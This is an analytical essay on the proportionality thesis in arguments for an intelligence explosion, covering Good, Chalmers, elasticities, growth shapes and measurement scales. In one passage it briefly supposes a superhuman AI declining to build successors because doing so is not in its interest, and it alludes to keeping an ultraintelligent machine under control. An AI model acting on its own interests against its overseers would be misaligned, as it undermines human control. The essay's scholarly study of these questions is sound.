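# The proportionality thesis and diminishing returns in arguments for an intelligence explosion

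## I. J. Good's argument and the premise it needs

An intelligence explosion is a process in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, until machines are far more intelligent than humans. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave the best-known argument for it in the 1960s. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have disputed since then whether such a process would continue or peter out. Much of the dispute is about one premise, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the proportionality thesis in 2010. The main rival view is that returns diminish, so that equal gains in a designer's intelligence produce smaller and smaller gains in the intelligence of what it designs.

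### Good's argument and its gap

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

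Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had used "explosive" to mean development far faster than any science had seen before. He also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely and gave no reason. His predicted dates for the first machine (1978 in the earlier paper, some time before 2000 in the later one) were wrong, but that leaves open what would follow its arrival. Another guess in the 1965 paper bears more directly on the argument. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, twice the money would make it ultraintelligent. This is a claim about the returns in intelligence from spending more money, and he offered no evidence for it.

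Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left implicit the repetition in which one machine creates a second, the second a third, and so on. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, and the series never ends, but no machine is ever as much as 22 per cent more intelligent than the first.

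The argument also does not establish how fast intelligence would grow. If each generation, meaning one full cycle of AI improving AI, raises intelligence by 10 per cent, intelligence doubles in about eight generations. That would take about two months if a generation lasts a week, but eighty years if it lasts ten years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

The gap remains. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation need not reduce the time the next one takes.

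### Chalmers's three premises

The most careful repair of the argument is by Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
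2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which made his forecast more cautious than those of most people who believed in an intelligence explosion.

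A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational: people might ban the work, or an AI+ might decide that building its own replacement was not in its interest. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to stop an explosion. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were simply whatever stops an explosion. Diminishing returns are therefore not a defeater. If machines cannot design anything much better than themselves, they have no unused capacity for a war or a ban to block, and the third premise is false. But Chalmers allowed that a limit on resources might count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was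 never there. A shortage of computing power for experiments is one such limit.

The first two premises are comparatively modest. To support the AI premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the AI+ premise, he needed only the assumption that the method that produces AI can be improved somewhat, as almost every computer program can be.

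The third premise has to get from AI slightly above human level to AI++, which is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, and Chalmers argued for it by repeating one step. δ is the amount by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator in intelligence. If every machine that exceeds its creator by at least δ can design a machine that exceeds itself by at least δ, the step repeats and reaches AI++ after a finite number of generations. If δ is a ratio of 10 per cent and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence (a figure Chalmers used as an illustration), 49 generations are enough.

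This closes the gap in Good's argument, but by assumption. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases converges to a limit. Chalmers (2012) answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions fix δ in advance, so the increases cannot shrink below it. That is logically correct, but the question then becomes whether any real series of machines would satisfy the definition, and the proportionality thesis is the support for thinking one would. Two years before the reply, Chalmers had called the thesis's possible failure "perhaps the most promising way for an opponent to resist". In the reply, he wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the thesis, and regretted that none of the 26 published commentaries had concentrated on it.

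The same reply includes a parody, from a teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks, that shows how much Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis. It defines a superteacher as someone whom we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would accept its conclusion. The obvious reason is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Someone who accepts Good's argument and rejects this one has to hold that designing machines differs from teaching in this respect.

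### Faster machines and more machines

People often use "intelligence explosion" for two other processes as well. One is a speed explosion, in which machines think faster without becoming more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, briefly described how this could happen in 1996, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. In his argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, a doubling of their speed lets them complete the next two years' worth of work in one year, the following two years' worth in six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), after which speed would be infinite.

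The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed to argue more fully for his claim that each doubling would keep taking two years of thinking. The second objection is more fundamental because a speed explosion also assumes proportionality, with research work as the input and faster chips as the output. It fails if each doubling takes more work than the last.

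The other process is a growing population of AI researchers. Chalmers credits the speed argument to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's equations track the size of a combined human and machine research community. Buying machine researchers enlarges the community, which makes computing costs fall faster, so the same money then buys more machines. If each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the size of the combined community becomes infinite in under five years. At a tenth of that spending, it takes about eleven. Solomonoff added that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and that his result depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, so he predicted only a hundredfold increase.

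Any of these can happen without the others, though they would reinforce one another. Chalmers also used speed and numbers as a fallback. Even if no design could be much more intelligent than a gifted human, a system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us. The distinction also matters for interpreting recent evidence, because many economic models track the cost of running a given level of AI. Ord says such models describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and that a model of an explosion in intelligence itself is still missing.

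### Shapes of growth

How explosive the growth would be depends on how its rate changes as the quantity grows. Under linear growth the quantity gains the same amount every year, and under exponential growth it gains the same percentage. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity rises. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes hyperbolic growth as one form that growth could take if AI systems speed up AI research. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and grow at first by 0.1 a year. The yearly gain then stays fixed in the linear case, is proportional to the quantity in the exponential case, and is proportional to its square in the hyperbolic case.

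| Years | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 20 | 3 | 7.4 | – |

The columns are hard to tell apart for the first few years, so a short run of data may not be enough to tell which kind of growth is happening. The hyperbolic column doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5 and again after another 1.25, which is the halving pattern of the speed explosion. Growth is called singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date, assuming the model held throughout. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without being singular, and that it stays non-singular as long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

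An explosion in Good's sense requires sustained fast growth, though intelligence need not become infinite. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares how long intelligence would take to increase a thousandfold at different growth rates. At 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years. Doubling every two years, it would take twenty. In a hyperbolic model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence reaches the thousandfold mark just before 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad uses world population to warn against assuming that fast growth will continue. Population grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 paper extended the curve to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around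 11 billion by 2100.

### Elasticity and three answers

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If a designer who is 1 per cent more intelligent can create a system that is 0.5 per cent more intelligent, the elasticity of design capacity with respect to intelligence is 0.5. The series that stalled below 22 per cent has this elasticity at every step. Under the proportionality thesis, the elasticity is one or more, although its value depends on how one measures intelligence.

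Chalmers grants that proportionality may fail for some systems or very far up the scale, but he finds it plausible for enough steps to reach AI++, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence. Thorstad replies that returns diminish too soon for that. Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so a fixed amount of research effort yields less and less progress, and he sees no reason for AI research to be an exception.

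Others make the outcome depend on whether a measurable quantity exceeds a threshold. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement an AI would get by applying its improved thinking to itself, and compared the answer to the number of new neutrons that each neutron causes in a nuclear pile. If that number is well below one, the process fizzles; if it is slightly above one, the process grows steadily; if it is far above one, the process explodes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a software intelligence explosion, which is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware and human labour held fixed. In that model, the explosion occurs if and only if a measure of returns built from elasticities is greater than one. Progress can accelerate even if each improvement in AI takes more research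 effort than the last, provided that AI's contribution to research grows quickly enough to make up the difference.

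## What the proportionality thesis says, and in what units

### Three versions of the thesis

In 2010, Chalmers proposed that every increase in intelligence, or at least every increase "of a certain sort", brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The same paper has a formal version, which compares ratios of scores. In 2012, Chalmers restated the thesis in terms of the step size δ. If one system in a certain class is more intelligent than another by δ, the systems it can design are also more intelligent by δ than those the other can design.

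The 2012 wording leaves open whether δ is a difference or a ratio. Suppose humans score 100 on some measure and build a machine that scores 110. If δ is a difference of 10 points, the next machines score 120, 130 and 140, and reaching 100 times the human score takes 990 generations. If δ is a ratio of 1.1, the next machines score about 121, 133 and 146, and reaching the same score takes 49 generations. With a fixed difference, the percentage gains shrink (10 per cent, then 9.1, then 8.3), so reading δ as a difference already assumes one kind of diminishing returns. Chalmers suggested a ratio, and his formal version requires one.

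### The formal version and its proof

The formal version works for any capacity that can have a score. It needs these definitions:

- A parameter is a rule that gives every cognitive system a positive number. A parameter G measures a capacity if systems with more of the capacity always have higher scores.
- G′(x) is the highest score on G among the systems that x is able to create. If G is intelligence, G′(x) is the design capacity of x.
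- G strictly tracks another parameter H if, whenever system a scores higher than system b on G, the ratio H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as the ratio G(a)/G(b).
- G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, every system with a high enough score on G is above that level.
- G is self-amplifying relative to x if x can create a system that scores higher than x does, and G strictly tracks G′ among the systems downstream from x. These are the systems that descend from x through a line of creators with ever higher scores.

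The proportionality thesis is the claim that intelligence strictly tracks design capacity. Rearranging the inequality shows that whenever a scores higher than b, G′(a)/G(a) is at least G′(b)/G(b). In other words, as systems get better, there is no fall in the percentage by which a system's best possible design outscores the system itself.

The proof that a self-amplifying capacity explodes is by induction:

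1. Let AI₀ be us. Since G is self-amplifying relative to us, we can create a system AI₁ that scores higher than we do. Let δ be the ratio of its score to ours, which is greater than one.
2. By strict tracking, the design capacity of AI₁ is at least δ times ours.
3. We were able to create AI₁, so our design capacity is at least as high as the score of AI₁. It follows that AI₁ can create a system AI₂ that scores at least δ times as high as AI₁.
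4. AI₂ now exceeds its creator by a ratio of at least δ, as AI₁ did, so the same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every system after it.

After n generations, the score is at least δⁿ times ours, so it exceeds any given level if n is large enough. If G loosely tracks some other capacity H, then H also exceeds any given level. As in the informal argument, this holds only if no defeater stops the systems from using their capacities.

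The second step compares a machine with its human creators, so the thesis has to hold between humans and machines before we can apply it among machines. If thousands of researchers build AI₁ together, "us" refers to the whole community, so the design capacity and the intelligence score in the proof must both be the community's. The machine must therefore be more intelligent than the community, not just any one researcher.

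Proportionality alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Suppose the best system anyone can create always scores 10 per cent below its creator. Design capacity then rises in proportion to intelligence, but each generation scores lower than the one before. This is why the definition of self-amplification also requires that we can create something better than ourselves. Chalmers calls the lack of this ability a failure of takeoff. With diminishing returns, we can create something better than ourselves, but each later generation improves on the last by a smaller margin. An upper limit on possible intelligence has the same effect once systems get close to it.

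*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who objects that arguments of this kind confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. The formal version avoids this mistake by distinguishing G from G′. But the definitions give no reason to believe that G and G′ rise together. Chalmers himself lists this as one way the thesis could fail, since more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

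### Working through the generations

Strict tracking requires the elasticity of G′ with respect to G to be at least one throughout. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each gain in intelligence is half the one before (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on). The elasticity is about one half, and intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting level. Walsh has this kind of case in mind when he says an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times while its total gain stays bounded.

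But an elasticity of one half is far below what the thesis requires, and values just below one give very different results. If the elasticity is constant at some ε below one and the first gain is 10 per cent, the line approaches a limit of 1.1 raised to the power 1/(1 − ε). The table applies this to a hundredfold gain, Chalmers's illustrative figure for AI++.

| Elasticity of G′ to G | Upper limit (start = 1) | Generations to a hundredfold gain |
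| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | never |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | never |
| 0.98 | 117 | 168 |
| 0.99 | about 13,800 | 66 |
| 1 | none | 49 |
| 1.05 | none | 26 |

So the thesis is sufficient for AI++ but somewhat stronger than necessary. With an elasticity of 0.98, returns diminish at every step and intelligence has an upper limit, but that limit is above the target. The larger the first step, the further below one the elasticity can be. If the first machine is twice as intelligent as its creators, an elasticity of 0.85 is enough for a hundredfold gain. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first machine would have to be more than ten times as intelligent as its creators.

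Conversely, the intelligence of a line of machines can grow without limit and still never explode in any useful sense. Suppose each generation's gain is 10 per cent divided by its number in the line, which gives 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on. These gains add up without limit, so intelligence eventually passes any level. But it takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to increase a hundredfold. At one generation per second, the hundredfold increase would take nearly two trillion years.

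The first two gains in this series are the same as in Chalmers's halving series, so two generations of data would not be enough to distinguish them. Ord makes the more general point that whether growth has a limit, or would reach infinity at a finite date, depends on the whole future course of returns, and later returns can make up for a low stretch. He would still count a measured elasticity above one as limited evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below one as limited evidence against it. He suggests also looking at how the elasticity is changing. It stays near one half in the halving series, while in the series with no limit it rises from about one half to two thirds, then three quarters, and approaches one without reaching it.

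### How much weaker the thesis can be

Chalmers offered several ways to weaken the thesis, and they make it considerably easier to defend.

First, the thesis can apply to a restricted class of systems, such as those with a certain architecture. Each member of the class must be able to create a better member, and we must be able to create one that is above human level. Someone still has to show that such a class exists and that we can build a system in it. If the class is defined simply as the systems that can create better versions of themselves, the thesis is true of it by definition, and the only remaining question is whether we can build such a system.

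The thesis can also be restricted to one value of δ. If a 10 per cent gain in the designer always gives at least a 10 per cent gain in the design, it doesn't matter what a 1 per cent gain would do. The thesis can also be restricted to a limited number of generations (Chalmers mentions 100), as long as they are enough to reach AI++. With all three restrictions, it covers only about 49 consecutive steps of 10 per cent in one family of machines. To refute it, an opponent would need to show that returns diminish within those steps, not just that they diminish eventually.

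In principle, the line need not start at human level either. It could start with a much less intelligent system, provided that system could design a better one, which could then do the same, and so on. Chalmers notes that humans are the clearest case of a system that might have this ability, and that it is not obvious whether anything less intelligent has it.

The most radical change is to do without intelligence altogether. Many people doubt that intelligence is a single property, or that it can be compared between humans and machines. Chalmers answers that any self-amplifying capacity will do for G. His example is programming ability. Perhaps we can create systems that program better than we do, and they can create still better programmers. H can then be any capacity we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, provided that programming ability loosely tracks it. The extra step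 may require more generations. If it takes a thousandfold gain in programming to get a hundredfold gain in reasoning, then we need 73 generations of 10 per cent instead of 49.

This makes the first half of the argument easier to test, since programming is easier to define than intelligence. But the argument then depends more on the correlation between G and H. Chalmers's examples of H include the capacities to do science, create weapons, bring about world peace and be happy, and he finds the correlation more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that G need only track the capacity to create systems with H. Better designers may be better at designing happy systems, if they choose to, even if they are no happier themselves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists transfer across domains among the things researchers have yet to examine, so the correlation is still an open empirical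 question, even for the systems of 2026.

### Percentages need a scale

Everything so far assumes that one system can meaningfully be called 10 per cent more intelligent than another. Whether it can depends on the kind of scale used to measure intelligence. In *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the statistician David Hand explains the psychologist S. S. Stevens's standard classification, which sorts scales by how one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, one can change the numbers in any way that preserves their order. On an interval scale, one can change the unit and move the zero, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is fixed and one can change only the unit.

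Percentages only make sense on a ratio scale. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* gives the example that "yesterday was n times as warm as today" has no fixed meaning on traditional temperature scales. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36.

Whether the thesis holds can depend on where the capability scale has its zero. Suppose four generations of machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each is 100 per cent better than the last, as strict tracking requires. If the zero is moved up by half a point, the scores become 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 7.5. The gains are then 200, 133 and 114 per cent, and strict tracking fails for the same machines. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), a formal model of recursive improvement, treats capability measures that differ only in their zero and unit as equivalent, then fixes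 one standard scale. Fixing a scale makes the percentages well defined, but does not show that they are the right ones.

Some changes of scale don't affect the argument. If we square every score, a 10 per cent gain becomes 21 per cent and a hundredfold gain becomes ten-thousandfold, but it still takes 49 generations to reach the same machine, and the elasticity of G′ to G is unchanged. Taking logarithms does affect the argument. Chalmers concedes that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A constant ratio on one scale is a constant difference on its logarithm, which is also how the ratio and difference versions of the thesis are related. So two people who disagree about whether returns diminish may be describing the same machines on different scales.

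The table shows an example in which each generation makes a tenth as many mistakes as the last.

| Generation | Tasks per failure | Logarithm of tasks per failure | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 99.99% |

Measured in tasks per failure, each generation is ten times as good as the last, and the thesis holds. On the logarithmic scale, the gains are 100 per cent, 50 per cent and 33 per cent, so the thesis fails, though there is no upper limit. In accuracy, the gains are 10 per cent, 0.9 per cent and 0.09 per cent, and accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. All three measures are reasonable. Accuracy is probably the natural choice for a spelling checker, but for a system that has to carry out thousands of steps without a mistake, tasks per failure is a better measure of what it can do.

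### Which conclusions survive a change of measure

Ord separates two problems with measuring intelligence. The well-known one is that people disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, thinks of it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. The second problem, which gets much less attention, is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, it would be unclear what numbers to give them. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, so steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in that measure.

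He then asks which conclusions depend on the choice of measure. Let A be a measure of intelligence and B its logarithm. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly. If A grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential, B grows only exponentially. So whether the machines' intelligence grows faster than exponentially depends on which measure is used.

Singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, is more robust to the choice of measure. If A goes to infinity, so does its logarithm B, and on the same date. For example, if A grows at a rate of A², then B grows at a rate of e^B, and both are singular. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If growth is singular on one measure, it is singular on every similar measure. In Chalmers's terms, similar measures loosely track each other.

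An intelligence explosion doesn't require anything to become infinite, so the conclusion that still holds isn't the one most people need. Claims of a hundredfold gain or a steady percentage gain per generation matter more, and taking the logarithm of the measure can change them.

Many measures also behave differently from one another. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. It could go to infinity at a finite date, while the fraction of tasks that the system gets right would only reach 100 per cent on that date. This is possible. Ord compares it to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from how something is described. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had one at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes it.

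Ord thinks that a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, has the same weakness. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system gets right about half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they are. But the system might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning from few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord raises a similar doubt about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Even unlimited effective compute might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks whose answers are hard to score clearly.

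In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter does the reverse, turning a bounded measure into an unbounded one. Suppose intelligence is just skill at chess, with perfect play at 1. A program whose intelligence I rises steadily to 1 shows no explosion on this scale, but its intelligence goes to infinity if we measure it by 1/(1 − I) instead. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5.

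That seems right for chess, but Hutter is less sure about the real world. He and the mathematician Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Scores on this measure lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can fully implement, has the highest score. At face value, this bound rules out an explosion. It certainly limits Chalmers's target, because a hundredfold gain is impossible if humans score above 0.01. Nobody knows where humans are on the scale. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top but cannot rule it out. He also notes that among very capable agents, a tiny advantage in score might decide who survives. If so, equal differences in score would not matter equally, which is a reason to doubt that the bounded scale is the natural one.

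### Attempts to find a natural unit

A natural unit of intelligence would settle much of this, but there isn't one. The closest attempt is *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), which measures AI ability in bits, on a ratio scale from zero to infinity. Its test asks a model to work out the pattern behind a sequence and continue it. Each hint that lets a reference language model find the continuation is scored by its length in bits plus the logarithm of the number of steps the reference model takes, and the item's difficulty is the lowest such score. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the items right.

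Twelve language models took the test, and the difficulty scores predicted their success well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 on the 51 items that passed all the checks. With this measure, a weak model can also set and score problems too hard for any current system. But the numbers depend on the reference model. For the strongest model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of success falls to one in three at 190 bits with one reference model and at 178 bits with another of the same size. The test also covers only sequences, so it would take further work to show that it measures general intelligence.

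Even if we accept bits as the unit, we still have to choose a scale. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search needed to solve the problem, so bits are a logarithm of search effort. Going from 100 to 110 bits is a 10 per cent gain in bits but about a thousandfold gain in search effort. A hundredfold gain in search effort adds less than 7 bits, while a hundredfold gain in bits, starting from 100, would mean 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as much search. The proportionality thesis is therefore a much stronger claim in bits than in search effort, and Hernández-Orallo's argument that bits are a well-founded unit does not establish which of the two matters for designing AI.

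Other measures avoid the problem of a unit by comparing models with one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. On this scale, capabilities have risen linearly over time, even though the method uses no information about dates. This regularity makes forecasting easier, but it isn't evidence that returns diminish, because the exponential of the same scores would show exponential growth. Epoch's Capabilities Index normalises the scores differently, which is fine for comparing models but means that a "10 per cent gain" on the index has no special meaning.

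The same ambiguity affects forecasts based on computing power. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and concludes that capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between. This uncertainty is partly about what AI systems will be able to do with more compute, and partly about what counts as twice the capability, which data on computing power can't settle.

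### What is left when the measure is a choice

Over a limited number of generations, the thesis has little content, because one can make it true or false by choosing the scale. Chalmers's definition of a measure requires only that it put systems in the right order, though he mentions that one might also want degrees of the score to match degrees of the capacity. So for any line of 49 machines, each better than its creator by however little, we can set the human score at 1, give the first machine 1.1, the second 1.21, and so on, multiplying by 1.1 each time. The scores are in the right order, every gain is 10 per cent, and the last machine scores over a hundred times as high as the humans who started the line, even if it is only slightly more capable than they are.

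So the argument depends mainly on the requirement that scores match something outside the scale. Chalmers imposes this requirement by restricting the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion by that measure would still be enormously significant. This reply works whether or not there is one true measure of intelligence, but it relies on intuitions about how much more intelligent one thing is than another. People may agree that a human is far more intelligent than a mouse but have no view on whether the ratio is ten or a million.

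The requirement does exclude some measures on which the thesis fails. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks idealised machines by the largest computable ordinals they know, ordinals being numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity. The paper argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the other's code and knows that it believes only mathematical truths. The designer could use this to find an ordinal larger than any the other machine knows, so the designer is always more intelligent. The thesis therefore fails on this measure, because no system can create a better one. But the assumption is strong, since engineers who train an AI system today have no guarantee that it believes only truths. The paper also suggests a way around the result, in which two machines build a third together while keeping parts of its code secret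 from each other.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection, arguing that ordinary computers can never create machines that compute more than ordinary computers can. Chalmers replied that even if this is true, intelligence can still vary enormously among ordinary computers, and that Bringsjord's notion of intelligence is too far from the usual one to matter. His reply also applies here, since a designer might always know larger ordinals than its creations and still be worse than they are at science or engineering.

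Speed is a harder case, because it is unclear whether a faster system is more intelligent in the usual sense. Chalmers assumed in 2010 that a system does not become more intelligent just by running faster. Hutter points out that the boundary is hard to draw, since many algorithms give better answers when they have more computing to use. In his reply, Chalmers suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and stipulating which of them count as gains in intelligence. Proportionality is easier to satisfy if both count than if only better algorithms do, even when the facts are the same.

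Some questions do not depend on the scale. One is whether a line of machines reaches a specific target, such as a system that could do the work of the Manhattan Project in a second. Rescaling changes the scores of the machines and the target together, so the same machines pass the target after the same number of generations. Another is whether the line stalls below something that is possible. If a system more intelligent than every machine in the line is possible, its score is an upper limit for all of theirs on any measure that gets the order right, so no rescaling can make the scores in the line grow without limit. This is the important difference between a line that levels off 21 per cent above humans, with much better designs possible, and one whose accuracy levels off at 100 per cent because there is nothing left to get wrong.

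The proportionality thesis can still help answer these questions if we use it to predict later generations from earlier ones. This requires a measure on which the percentage gains hold steady for long enough to reach the target. We have to choose the measure before seeing the results, because a scale adjusted afterwards until the gains look steady can't be used to predict anything. Whether such a measure exists is an empirical question.

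Economists have mostly responded by measuring something other than intelligence. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli notes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units". One can't say how much a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the efficiency of AI, or how much harder it makes the next improvement, without first choosing a scale. Replacing the level of technology with its square would halve both numbers but leave their ratio unchanged. His model tracks how efficiently AI does research tasks and what share of them it can do. Each has a ratio of this kind, and a self-sustaining acceleration requires each ratio to be high enough on its own. He estimates both ratios from quantities that do have units, such as the amount of computing that a fixed task takes and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

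## The case for proportionality

The first defenders of the proportionality thesis had no such estimates. They argued from historical examples and from how much evolution had produced with methods far cruder than an engineer's.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers argued directly for the thesis in two sentences. He expected a 10 per cent gain in intelligence-related capacities to bring breakthroughs that would raise the next generation by significantly more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average human. The difference in their design capacities seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs "nothing of importance". If small differences between designers generally produce large differences between their designs, the elasticity of design capacity is well above one.

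Thorstad replies that the first sentence only restates the thesis, so the argument depends on Turing's case. He then objects that this case covers only one moment. A sceptic can accept that returns were more than proportional in the earliest days of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, and still deny that they stay that high through a long series of improvements. Even the weakened thesis requires about 49 consecutive steps of 10 per cent, and Turing's case provides only one, from the period when high returns were most likely.

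The example also switches capacities, starting with a difference in people's design capacity and ending with a difference in how intelligent their machines are. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such machines, in which case intelligence and design capacity do not reliably rise together. Chalmers's formal version could avoid this problem, because it allows any self-amplifying capacity to replace intelligence. The claim would then be that a small difference in people's design capacity makes a large difference in the design capacity of their machines. Thorstad thinks this also fails, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small. Turing designed a computer and others did not, which is evidence that the gap was large.

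The point about Turing's machines is somewhat weaker now that computers have some design capacity, although it took decades of human work to give it to them. Ord lists cases in which AI has done a small part of designing AI. It found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and by 2026 it was helping to write the code of new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

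The point about the size of the gap still stands and seems hard to answer. Strict tracking compares percentages, and no percentage can be calculated from "nothing of importance" because it has no score. The example also compares what two people did, while the thesis is about what designers can do. It would be fairer to compare Turing with an average person who had his education and spent years on the problem.

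### Climbing and leaping

A line of machines could also stall because no improvement is within reach. We can picture every possible mind as a point in a landscape whose height represents intelligence. A designer who makes small changes and keeps the ones that help is hill-climbing. This process can end at a local maximum, where every small step leads down even though there are higher peaks elsewhere.

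Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop progress near the human level, because the landscape has an enormous number of dimensions and therefore of paths. If each of 20 features of a mind independently had an even chance that no small change to it would help, the chance that no small change to any of them would help would be about one in a million. Real features are not independent, so the number is only an illustration, but a designer who can vary more features has more ways to improve the mind.

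A designer can also do what Chalmers calls hill-leaping, which means seeing a promising region of the design space some distance away and building there directly. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. Wheels are efficient, but few useful intermediate forms lead up to one. Evolution cannot aim at a design that works only once it is complete, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel and then build it.

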